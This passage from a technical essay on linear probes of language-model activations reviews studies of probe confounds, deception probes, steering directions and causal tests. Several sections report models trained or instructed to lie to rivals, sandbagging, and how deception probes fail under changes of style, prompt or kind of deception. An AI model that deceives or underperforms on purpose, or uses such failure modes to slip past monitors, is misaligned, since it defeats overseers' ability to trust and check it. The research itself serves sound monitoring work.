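A few exceptions to the correlation may not fix this. If 80% of the French texts and 20% of the English ones are recipes, the difference of class means gives neurons 1 and 2 weights of 1 and 1.8, and English recipes still score higher than French articles. The AUROC is 0.96 on held-out texts with the same proportions, but 0.75 on a test set where half of each language's texts are recipes. Logistic regression with a weak penalty would put nearly all its weight on neuron 1 here, because relying on neuron 2 would increase the loss on the exceptions. Real activations are noisier, and the logistic probes of Mueller and colleagues did get worse when concepts were strongly correlated.

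Much of a probe's score can come from a property correlated with the labelled one. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), an emotion probe picked the right one of ten emotions for 63.6% of held-out descriptions, against 10.6% with shuffled labels. A classifier given only which words each text contained, and no activations, scored 54.6%. Word choice is legitimate evidence of emotion, but the activations seem to add about nine points to what the words already reveal, rather than the 53 suggested by the comparison with shuffled labels.

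### The true answer or the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) studied a case where the companion matches the label on every fitting example. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters, and a code that changes on every trial sets which letter stands for which value, so the letter alone reveals neither the bit nor the prescribed answer.

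On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted there could equally be called a "truth probe" or a "prescribed-answer probe". On rival trials they are always opposite, so if the probe has an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth, it must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu fitted probes at the last token before the answer, once on ally trials only and once on both ally and rival trials, and tested them on held-out rival trials. Some models had learned the game through reinforcement learning, while others were only instructed to deceive rivals. The table gives the results at the final layer.

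| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, fitted on allies | Truth AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained but gave all rivals the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained but gave all rivals the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

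A linear probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovers the true bit perfectly from the same activations (last column), so the score of 0.006 does not mean that training taught these models to hide the truth or to stop representing it. This probe does more than reverse the ally-fitted one. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role. No weighted sum of the two can produce it, so the layer must contain something more. In every model whose ally-fitted probe reversed at the final layer, an ally-fitted probe at some earlier layer ranked rival trials perfectly.

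The design has limits, most of which Jayabahu points out. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, 700 against 350, with no comparison at equal size. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may read a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which makes copying unlikely. In Llama, it reached only 0.87 and 0.96 in two runs. These results don't show that the model uses the bit it stores.

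Refitting a probe for each condition can produce a similar illusion. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had truth AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, as if the wording changed how the model represents the truth. A single probe, fitted on one reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on rival trials. Freezing is not always better. Probes fitted on the stated bit and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit, where refitted probes reached 1.000.

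### Deception probes on new data

Developers would like to use probes to detect when a model is deceiving someone, but the usual training data have the same weakness. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements under two system prompts, one asking it to pretend to be honest and the other deceptive, and labelled each example by its prompt. Their probes scored above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading, but sometimes flagged honest answers.

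In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines the performance of such probes. They fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens the probes read. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. The prompts' share was similar in Llama 3.3 70B, at 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma sweep included only three layers.

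They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and outright lying, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. Using the single probe that did best on a small validation set raised this by 0.032, while choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because they chose each probe by its score on the test data. There is some evidence that these choices generalise, since the best probe on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

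Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is several different things, and that organisations should build a probe for the kind they fear most. They also infer that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but their examples of errors suggest that the standard probe may instead detect that a model is playing a role or has a reason to lie. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation.

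In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) fitted probes to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. The probes scored at least 0.998 on held-out questions. But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the 4B and 27B models, which Kumar checked separately, the probes detected these examples as well as real lies (0.998 to 1.000). The probes appear to detect the instruction to lie rather than whether the model followed it.

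The same probes failed when a prompt asked the model to answer in a particular style, such as a pirate's or a robot's. Across eight styles, the mean AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the whole problem.

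Varied training data accounts for only a small part of the 27B model's rise from 0.485 to 0.983. The first experiment read layer 27 and the second read layer 34, where a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the four test styles. Adding varied training data raised that score to 0.983. Kumar mentions the change of layer as a limitation. The result also suggests that the choice of layer can matter more than the three-layer sweep by Natarajan and colleagues implied.

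### Training data or representation

Kumar also found that probes transferred badly between three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. In the 27B model, the probe fitted on factual questions scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. Refitting each probe at the best layer for the new data did not help on average. Kumar argues that transfer is poor because models store different kinds of deception in different places, increasingly so in larger models.

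Probes restricted to the single direction along which activations vary most scored 0.61 to 0.80. This shows only that the useful direction is not the one with the most variation. Kumar takes it to refute the idea that deception lies along one direction, but that argument does not work, because every linear probe reads a single direction, including the ones that scored 0.998 or more.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe for deceptive role-play on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Its AUROC was 0.706 on one of the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions of greatest variation. Probes fitted directly on the new data,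 using only these components, had AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950. The signal was therefore present in the new activations, which suggests that the original probe did worse because its fit gave weight to the wrong components.

Yoo and Skapars tested whether role-play data could produce a better probe by searching for a small set of components on which a probe fitted only to role-play would transfer. With 8 to 15 components, this probe nearly matched the probes fitted on the new data for insider trading and sandbagging. The search used labels from the new datasets, so it shows that a good subset exists but is not a usable method.

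Another method needs no such labels. A language model described what each component seemed to represent in the role-play data and rated how general it was. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading dataset, which is 78% of the possible gain according to the search. On sandbagging, it rose from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25% of the possible gain.

These results are partly compatible with Kumar's. The searches for different datasets chose mostly different components, and only five appeared in more than one selection. So the directions in role-play data that transfer to insider trading may differ from those that transfer to sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Probes fitted directly on each of their ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them, and the researchers attribute the poor transfer to real differences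 between kinds of deception.

The training data are the better-supported culprit for failures under a change of style or prompt, since changing the examples or the weights recovered the signal from the same model. For transfer between kinds of deception, neither explanation has won. Each dataset has its own companions, and a probe that reads one of them can fail on the next dataset even if the model stores deception along a common direction. Scores far below 0.5, such as 0.147, hint at this. A probe that read nothing relevant would score about 0.5, whereas a reversed ranking suggests a property that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. (Jayabahu did not reproduce these failures and does not claim to explain them.)

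An experiment could help determine whether different kinds of deception share a common direction by fitting one probe to several kinds, varying style and prompt independently of the label, and testing the probe on a held-out kind. Success would show that a common direction exists. Failure would favour separate representations if a probe fitted to the held-out kind succeeds.

### Building a dataset that separates a property from its companions

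A dataset can rule out only the correlated properties that its author thinks of, so the first step is to list them. For "is in French", the list might include topic, length, source, formality and the presence of accented characters. A classifier trained on these properties alone, without activations, then shows how much of the probe's score they could explain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for probes that sort words into categories, using each word's frequency, length, spacing and similar properties as the baseline.

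The next step is to include every combination of property and companion. For French and recipes, the four equal groups are French recipes, other French texts, English recipes and other English texts. The recipe feature then has the same average in both languages, so even the difference of class means gives it no weight. Ten yes-or-no companions would need 1,024 combinations for each label, which is rarely practical. Assigning the companions at random, independently of the label, achieves nearly the same balance with fewer examples. Jayabahu's changing letter codes worked this way and left a correlation of at most 0.05 between the letter and the prescribed answer.

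Pairs of texts meant to differ only in the property can also work, but changing the property may introduce another difference along with it. In the deception datasets, both versions of a pair contained the same statement, so its topic could not explain a high score. But the system prompt differed in every pair, so the probe could have detected the prompt instead of deception. Separating the two requires examples where the model lies under an honest prompt and tells the truth under a deceptive one, or lies with no relevant prompt.

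When the properties that correlate with a label are hard to balance, a researcher can hold them fixed while shuffling the labels. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles labels only among words of similar frequency, length and type. A probe that uses only these properties scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, because the shuffle preserves their correlation with the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling labels only among states at the same position lowered the AUROC for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes must use more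 than position. The number of shuffles limits the strength of such evidence, because with 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The test set should contain values of the companion (a property that tends to occur with the labelled one) that the training set lacks. Kumar left out four styles. Jayabahu left out two of four question templates, and a frozen probe still scored 0.93 to 0.98 on them in the later layers. Frank left out one politically sensitive subject at a time, and the probes averaged 93.8% to 100% at each model's best layer. But leaving out a subject only helps with companions that vary between subjects. All of Frank's control prompts were about subjects unconnected with the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe for "is about China" might pass the same test.

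Researchers should report one frozen probe's score separately for each combination of the property and its companion. An average over all combinations can hide a failure in the small group where the two disagree, such as French texts that are not recipes. If the new dataset is larger than the old one, they should also refit the old probe on the same number of examples, to separate the effect of balance from that of size.

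For deception, the missing combinations are the hardest to collect. A model may have learned to deceive without yet being caught, in which case there are no labelled lies to include. Kumar planned a sandbagging dataset but dropped it because the models mostly refused to fail on purpose.

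## Why the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that stores it

Even a probe that responds only to the labelled property can point in a different direction from the one that stores the feature. To read feature 1 without interference, the probe's weight vector w needs w·a₁ = 1, with w·a₂, w·a₃ and the rest close to 0, where aᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. If a₁ overlaps with the other feature directions, a w parallel to a₁ would also respond to those features, so w must point in a different direction.

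### Cat and happy

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose a layer with two neurons stores cat along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 then responds to both features, while neuron 2 responds only to happy. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels happy and leaves cat, so the probe (1, −1) reads cat exactly. The probe (0, 1.41) reads happy exactly.

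The cat probe gives neuron 2 as large a weight as neuron 1, although neuron 2 carries no information about cats on its own. The probe direction is also at 45° to the cat direction. This does no harm when reading, but it matters when steering:

| Vector added to the activation | Change in cat reading | Change in happy reading |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the cat direction | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −1), the cat probe | +2 | −1.41 |
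| (0.5, −0.5), half the cat probe | +1 | −0.71 |

The vector (1, −1) equals twice the cat direction minus 1.41 times the happy direction, so adding it makes the text more about cats and less happy. We cannot detect this side effect from the cat probe's score, which rises by 1 whether we add (1, 0) or (0.5, −0.5).

If a probe direction w and a feature direction a satisfy w·a = 1, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 divided by the product of their lengths, so the angle can be large when the vectors are long. Garg and colleagues prove that the angle can approach 90° for every feature in a layer at once. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors, add the same long vector to every feature direction, and add a second long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe direction. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, each feature direction is at about 84° to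 its own probe direction, while any two feature directions are only about 26° apart. The probes still read every feature accurately. If all the vectors have a length close to 1, each probe must point nearly along its own feature direction.

The angle between the two directions also depends on the coordinates. If we describe the same layer by two new coordinates, the values of cat and happy, the cat direction and the cat probe are both (1, 0). By the earlier proof about changes of basis, if h becomes Ah, a feature direction a becomes Aa and a probe's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. These transformations are the same only when A is a rotation. Adding a feature direction is therefore the same intervention in any coordinates, but adding a probe's weights is a different intervention after a stretch.

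### What each fitting method finds

As with French and recipes, a feature that is equally common in both classes cancels out of the difference of class means. If half of the cat texts and half of the other texts are happy, the difference is (1, 0), which is the cat feature's direction. If 80% of the cat texts and 20% of the others are happy, the difference is (1.42, 0.42), which tilts 17° towards happy. In general, the difference of means includes every other feature's direction, multiplied by the difference in that feature's average value between the classes.

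Least squares without a penalty gives (1, −1) in both cases, because that is the only probe that predicts cat without error. Unpenalised logistic regression tends to the same direction when the four combinations of cat and happy all occur. A ridge penalty turns the fit back towards the feature direction. With cat and happy independent and equally variable, ridge regression finds:

| Penalty per example (λ/n) ÷ variance of each feature | Direction of the weights | Angle to the cat direction |
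|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 27° |
| 2 | (1, −0.2) | 11° |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° |

Tilting the probe away from the happy direction improves cat detection only if happy would otherwise cause errors. When both features are 0 or 1, the cat direction (1, 0) and the tilted direction (1, −1) both separate texts with and without a cat perfectly. If happy is instead 0 or 3, a happy text without a cat scores 2.12 along the cat direction, and a cat text that isn't happy scores 1. The AUROC of the cat direction falls to 0.75, while that of (1, −1) stays at 1.

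### Filters and patterns in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they fitted linear classifiers to brain recordings and took large weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, as the cat probe does. In a noisier example, the best classifier gives a sensor with no information about the task twice the weight of the informative sensor.

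Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights w the filter, and they call the direction in which the signal appears the pattern. They prove that for a single probe the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's score. For independent features, Σw is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's variance and by the direction's overlap with w. The cat probe's weights have no overlap with the happy direction, so Σw points along the cat direction.

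To test this, they simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors, where a distractor contributed 60% of the recording and the signal 10%. The weights of unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three methods, although their weights had looked very different.

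Haufe and colleagues conclude that a penalty does not make weights interpretable. The ridge example suggests an exception, because a strong enough L2 penalty aligns the weights with the pattern. But researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best predictions, as Haufe and colleagues did, and that penalty may leave much of the tilt.

### Truth directions in language models

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made a similar comparison for language models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They fitted probes to true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", then used the probes' directions to make Llama 2 models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. They tested this on a different subject, the meanings of Spanish words. An effect of 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong label as it normally is in the right one.

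With probes fitted to statements about cities, the logistic regression direction had effects of 0.13 (false to true) and 0.19 (true to false) in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the difference of class means had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts away from features that overlap with truth, even when those features are unrelated to the label. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap mostly disappeared, with effects of 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means.

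The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, according to the probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For logistic regression, this push is the projection of the difference of means onto the probe direction, so it is always shorter than the difference of means. If the two directions were 75° apart, it would be about a quarter as long, and its weaker effect could be partly due to this shorter length.

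Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, corrected for this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which they measured as the change in a model's next-word predictions on unrelated text. They also tested a whole family of directions:

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ tilts the direction away from variation within the classes, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They applied this family of directions to truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

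Detection worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large, which put the direction closer to the difference of means. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

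How well the best probe worked for steering depended on the property. For truthfulness, it had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more effect. That advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for fitting and steering. They computed their directions from a formula instead of training logistic probes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary probes.

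### Why unpenalised fits load on quiet directions

A probe's direction can also differ from the feature direction because of directions that carry almost no signal. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) analyses this for regression probes, which predict a number such as a person's year of birth, and compares ordinary least squares with ridge regression.

Their derivation describes each activation by its principal components. Changing to these coordinates is a rotation, so it doesn't affect a ridge fit. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, the squared error has no terms that combine the weights of two components, and each weight can be found separately. For one component with value zⱼ on example j and a target fⱼ, both centred on zero, the best weight w minimises

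Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n then gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the component and the target, and the variance is that of the component. Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a component that hardly varies can get a large weight from a tiny covariance.

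Sampling noise alone can produce such a covariance. If a component with standard deviation σ is unrelated to a target of standard deviation 1, their covariance in a sample of n examples is typically about σ/√n. The unpenalised weight is then about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty, the weight shrinks towards zero as σ does, because the denominator is at least λ/n.

With 8,000 examples, consider one component that really is related to the target, with a correlation of 0.5, and one that is unrelated and very quiet:

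| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| related | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| unrelated | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the weight vector is at 77° to the related component. The unrelated component still changes the score by only about 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011, compared with 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the related one. But adding the weight vector to an activation moves it mostly along the unrelated component.

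Very strong penalties have the opposite weakness. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which are large for components that vary a lot. In the layer of Llama 2 7B that Emneby and colleagues studied, the largest component has a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. Sampling noise alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8 with an unrelated target of standard deviation 1, more than the related component's covariance in the table. The difference of class means is also a covariance, up to scale, so it has the same weakness when there are few examples. An intermediate penalty suppresses both kinds of noise.

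### Distributed alignment search

To judge which probe direction the network responds to, Emneby and colleagues needed a reference direction that did not come from a probe. They used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced to find a variable that is spread over many neurons. The method begins with a guess about the variable the network computes and what its output should be for each value. It then repeats these steps:

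1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the activations.
2. Rotate both activation vectors into new coordinates.
3. Replace one or more chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back, let the network finish, and compare its output with the output it should give if only the variable had changed.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

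Geiger and colleagues use a two-neuron network that computes whether two inputs are both 1 to show why a rotation is needed. Neuron 1 is 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, neuron 2 is 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the network outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds 1.8. If neuron 1 stood for the first input, copying its value from the source input (1, 1) to the base input (0, 1) should change the output to "yes". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "no". Rotating the activation by 20° recovers the original inputs as coordinates, and copying the first coordinate from the source gives "yes". Like a linear probe, the method can therefore find variables in a layer of polysemantic neurons.

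For a single direction v of length 1, the swap adds (v·Δ)v to the base activation, where Δ is the source activation minus the base activation. The swap uses v both to read the feature and to write it, so it cannot be exact when features overlap. With v = (1, 0), the swap changes cat by the difference in cat plus 0.71 times the difference in happy. An exact swap would read with the cat probe and write with the cat direction, adding ((1, −1)·Δ) × (1, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version of the method that replaces the rotation with any learnable invertible map, which allows such swaps.

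### Results on a toy transformer and on birth years

Emneby and colleagues first tested the theory on a small transformer that predicts symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor has to track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. They fitted probes to these three probabilities, called the belief state, using every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. The correct output for any belief state is known exactly, so they could change the belief through the probe's directions and check the network's predictions.

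The second test used Llama 2 7B and prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The probes predicted the year of birth from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. For each direction, the researchers replaced one person's component along it with another person's and measured whether the model's predicted decade moved to the other person's decade.

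Probe loss is the mean squared error of the probe's prediction, and intervention loss is the mean squared error of the network's output after the intervention. For ridge regression, the table shows the penalty with the lowest intervention loss. Distributed alignment search does not fit a probe, so its probe loss comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards.

| Network | Direction from | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to alignment search |
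|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama 2 7B | least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| | alignment search | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On the toy transformer, the least-squares probe had about a fortieth of the ridge probe's error, but its intervention loss was about 110 times as high. On Llama, changing the activation along the least-squares direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as leaving the activation alone, while the ridge direction roughly halved the loss. Alignment search found the best direction for changing the model's answer but the worst for reading the birth year. That direction had a probe loss of 0.689 on a target with a variance of 1,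 so it accounts for only about 31% of the variance.

The ridge probes' closeness to the alignment search directions is informative because their weights were fitted only to predict the target. Interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen penalties. On Llama, increasing the penalty first turned the probe towards the alignment search direction and then away from it. The probe largely ignored the component with a variance of 25,570, so it was not simply following the largest variation.

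Held-out tests showed that the least-squares probe overfit on Llama but not on the toy transformer. With 80% of the Llama data used for fitting and 20% for testing, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). On held-out toy sequences, the least-squares probe had a much lower loss than the ridge probe (0.00043 against 0.0049), yet interventions along its directions still had almost no effect. A probe can therefore generalise very well and still point in a direction that hardly affects the network.

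In the toy transformer, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. A variance that small could be rounding error, and Emneby and colleagues do not say where its covariance with the target comes from. The intervention also used the smallest push that changes the probe's reading by the desired amount. That push shrinks as the probe's weights grow, so a weak effect was likely. On Llama, swapping values along a direction with a variance of 0.021 changes the activation very little. The tests therefore show that natural variation along these directions does not affect the output, but they did not include much larger pushes.

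The components with large weights might affect the output in combination even though each one alone does not. Emneby and colleagues tested this by restricting alignment search to the components that least squares weighted most heavily. The search found no effective direction among the top seven in the toy transformer, which held over 99.9% of the squared weight, or among the top 100 in Llama. Those 100 held only 34.8% of the squared weight, so the Llama test left most of the probe unexamined.

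The theory covers only regression probes, while most probes in practice are logistic. The experiments include only one language model and one property of its inputs, and even the best direction gave predictions that were off by about 2.5 decades (the square root of 6.42). Emneby and colleagues also note that they have proved only that ridge regression removes a flaw in least squares, not that it finds the directions the network uses.

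Alignment search is also an imperfect reference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a swap along a direction can affect the output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. For example, suppose neuron 1 copies the input but connects to nothing, neuron 2 is always 0 but strongly influences the output, and neuron 3 carries the input to the output. A swap along the sum of neurons 1 and 2 reads the input from neuron 1 and writes it to neuron 2, so it can change the output as a swap of neuron 3 would. Emneby and colleagues tried to reduce this risk on Llama by using only values that occur on real inputs. But according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a learned swap can activate such a pathway without pushing the activation beyond its natural scale. The ridge direction is less vulnerable to this problem because its weights did not come from interventions.

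### Interpreting the weights and choosing a direction

A probe may put a large weight on a neuron because the neuron carries the feature, or because it carries something the probe has to subtract. A small weight doesn't show that the neuron lacks the feature, and the sign of a weight doesn't show whether the neuron becomes more or less active when the feature is present. In the two-sensor example, Haufe and colleagues conclude only that at least one of the two sensors carries the signal.

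For the same reason, comparing two probes by the angle between their weights is misleading. The cat and happy probes have a cosine similarity of −0.71, as if the features were nearly opposites, but the feature directions have a cosine similarity of +0.71.

Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a vector that is easier to interpret. For an unpenalised least-squares probe, this vector is the covariance between each neuron and the label, which for a yes-or-no label is proportional to the difference of class means. For a logistic or penalised probe, it shows what varies with the probe's score, whether or not the score tracks the labelled property. If a probe trained to detect French actually detects recipes, the result will mostly be the recipe direction.

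Fitted weights with a penalty chosen on held-out data are usually better for detecting a feature, because their tilt away from other features makes them accurate. But the tilt suits the mix of features in the training data and may be wrong for another mix. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the covariance correction only when the test data came from the same source as the training data, and used the plain difference of means elsewhere. On their larger models, the plain difference of means generalised about as well as logistic regression.

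For steering, the difference of means is a better starting point than the best probe if other features are balanced between the classes. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest also trying a few directions between the two and comparing them at equal levels of side effects. When the target is numerical, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect on the network's output.

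Steering has little effect on some properties even with a good estimate of the difference of means. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering towards a continent raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but steering towards properties related to whether a number is odd or even typically raised it by less than 0.01. The paper explains such failures by a mismatch between the direction that separates the classes and the directions the model's output layer reads. In five models, steering worked better for properties that were better organised in that output space, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

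## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe's score depends only on the activations it reads and on the labels. If we deleted every later layer of the network, the score would stay exactly the same, so it cannot show by itself that those layers use the property. For "is in French", we need to separate four claims:

1. The activations contain information about whether the text is in French.
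2. A linear probe can extract this information.
3. The model's output depends on it.
4. We know the steps by which the network produces the information and then uses it.

A good score on held-out texts supports the first two claims. The third requires an intervention, and the fourth requires finding the components involved and working out what each does.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a finer scale with six levels:

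| Level | What the claim says about "is in French" |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts French from the activations better than a stated baseline that ignores them |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder, such as a linear probe, recovers the French value to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | We have recovered the French direction itself, up to its sign and length |
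| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the French feature changes the output by the route we claim |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | Our account predicts the results of interventions that we did not use to build it |

A successful linear probe usually reaches level 2. But Shi and colleagues define level 2 by R², and interference can leave a probe with an excellent AUROC and a tiny R². Such a probe works well as a detector but reaches only level 1.

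The levels do not build on one another in a strict order, so each needs its own test. A feature can be readable while its direction is unknown (level 2 without level 3), and a reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing its computation (level 4 without level 6). A later layer may use a feature without recovering its value as accurately as level 2 requires.

### What an untrained network makes readable

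Layers with random weights provide the best argument against inferring that a model uses whatever a probe can read. A linear probe can read an enormous number of functions from these layers, even though no training has shaped them for any purpose.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear probes can read the "and" of any two features from a layer with random weights. The layer receives m yes-or-no features, only a few of them active at once. Each neuron adds up its weights for the active features and applies a ReLU. If the layer has enough neurons, a separate probe can read each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, such as "is in French and mentions a dog", to within a small error ε.

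The probe for this pair gives a neuron the weight +1 if the neuron's weights for French and for dogs have the same sign, and −1 if they have opposite signs. On an English text about a dog, the neurons' values don't depend on their French weights, so the +1s and −1s cancel on average. On a French text about a dog, each neuron adds its two weights, and the sum tends to be further from zero when they share a sign. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but the positive sums are large enough that the same-sign neurons still have a higher average value. If the random weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is active, that average is 0.80, against 0.33 for the opposite-sign neurons. The probe's score is then positive, and dividing it by its expected value scales it to 1.

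With 1,000 neurons, 100 features and two active features per input, the score averages 1 for the right pair and 0 for any other, with a typical error of about 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore rarely wrong for any one pair. The same 1,000 neurons support a probe for each of the 4,950 pairs. For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons required grows like 1/ε² but only as a power of log m.

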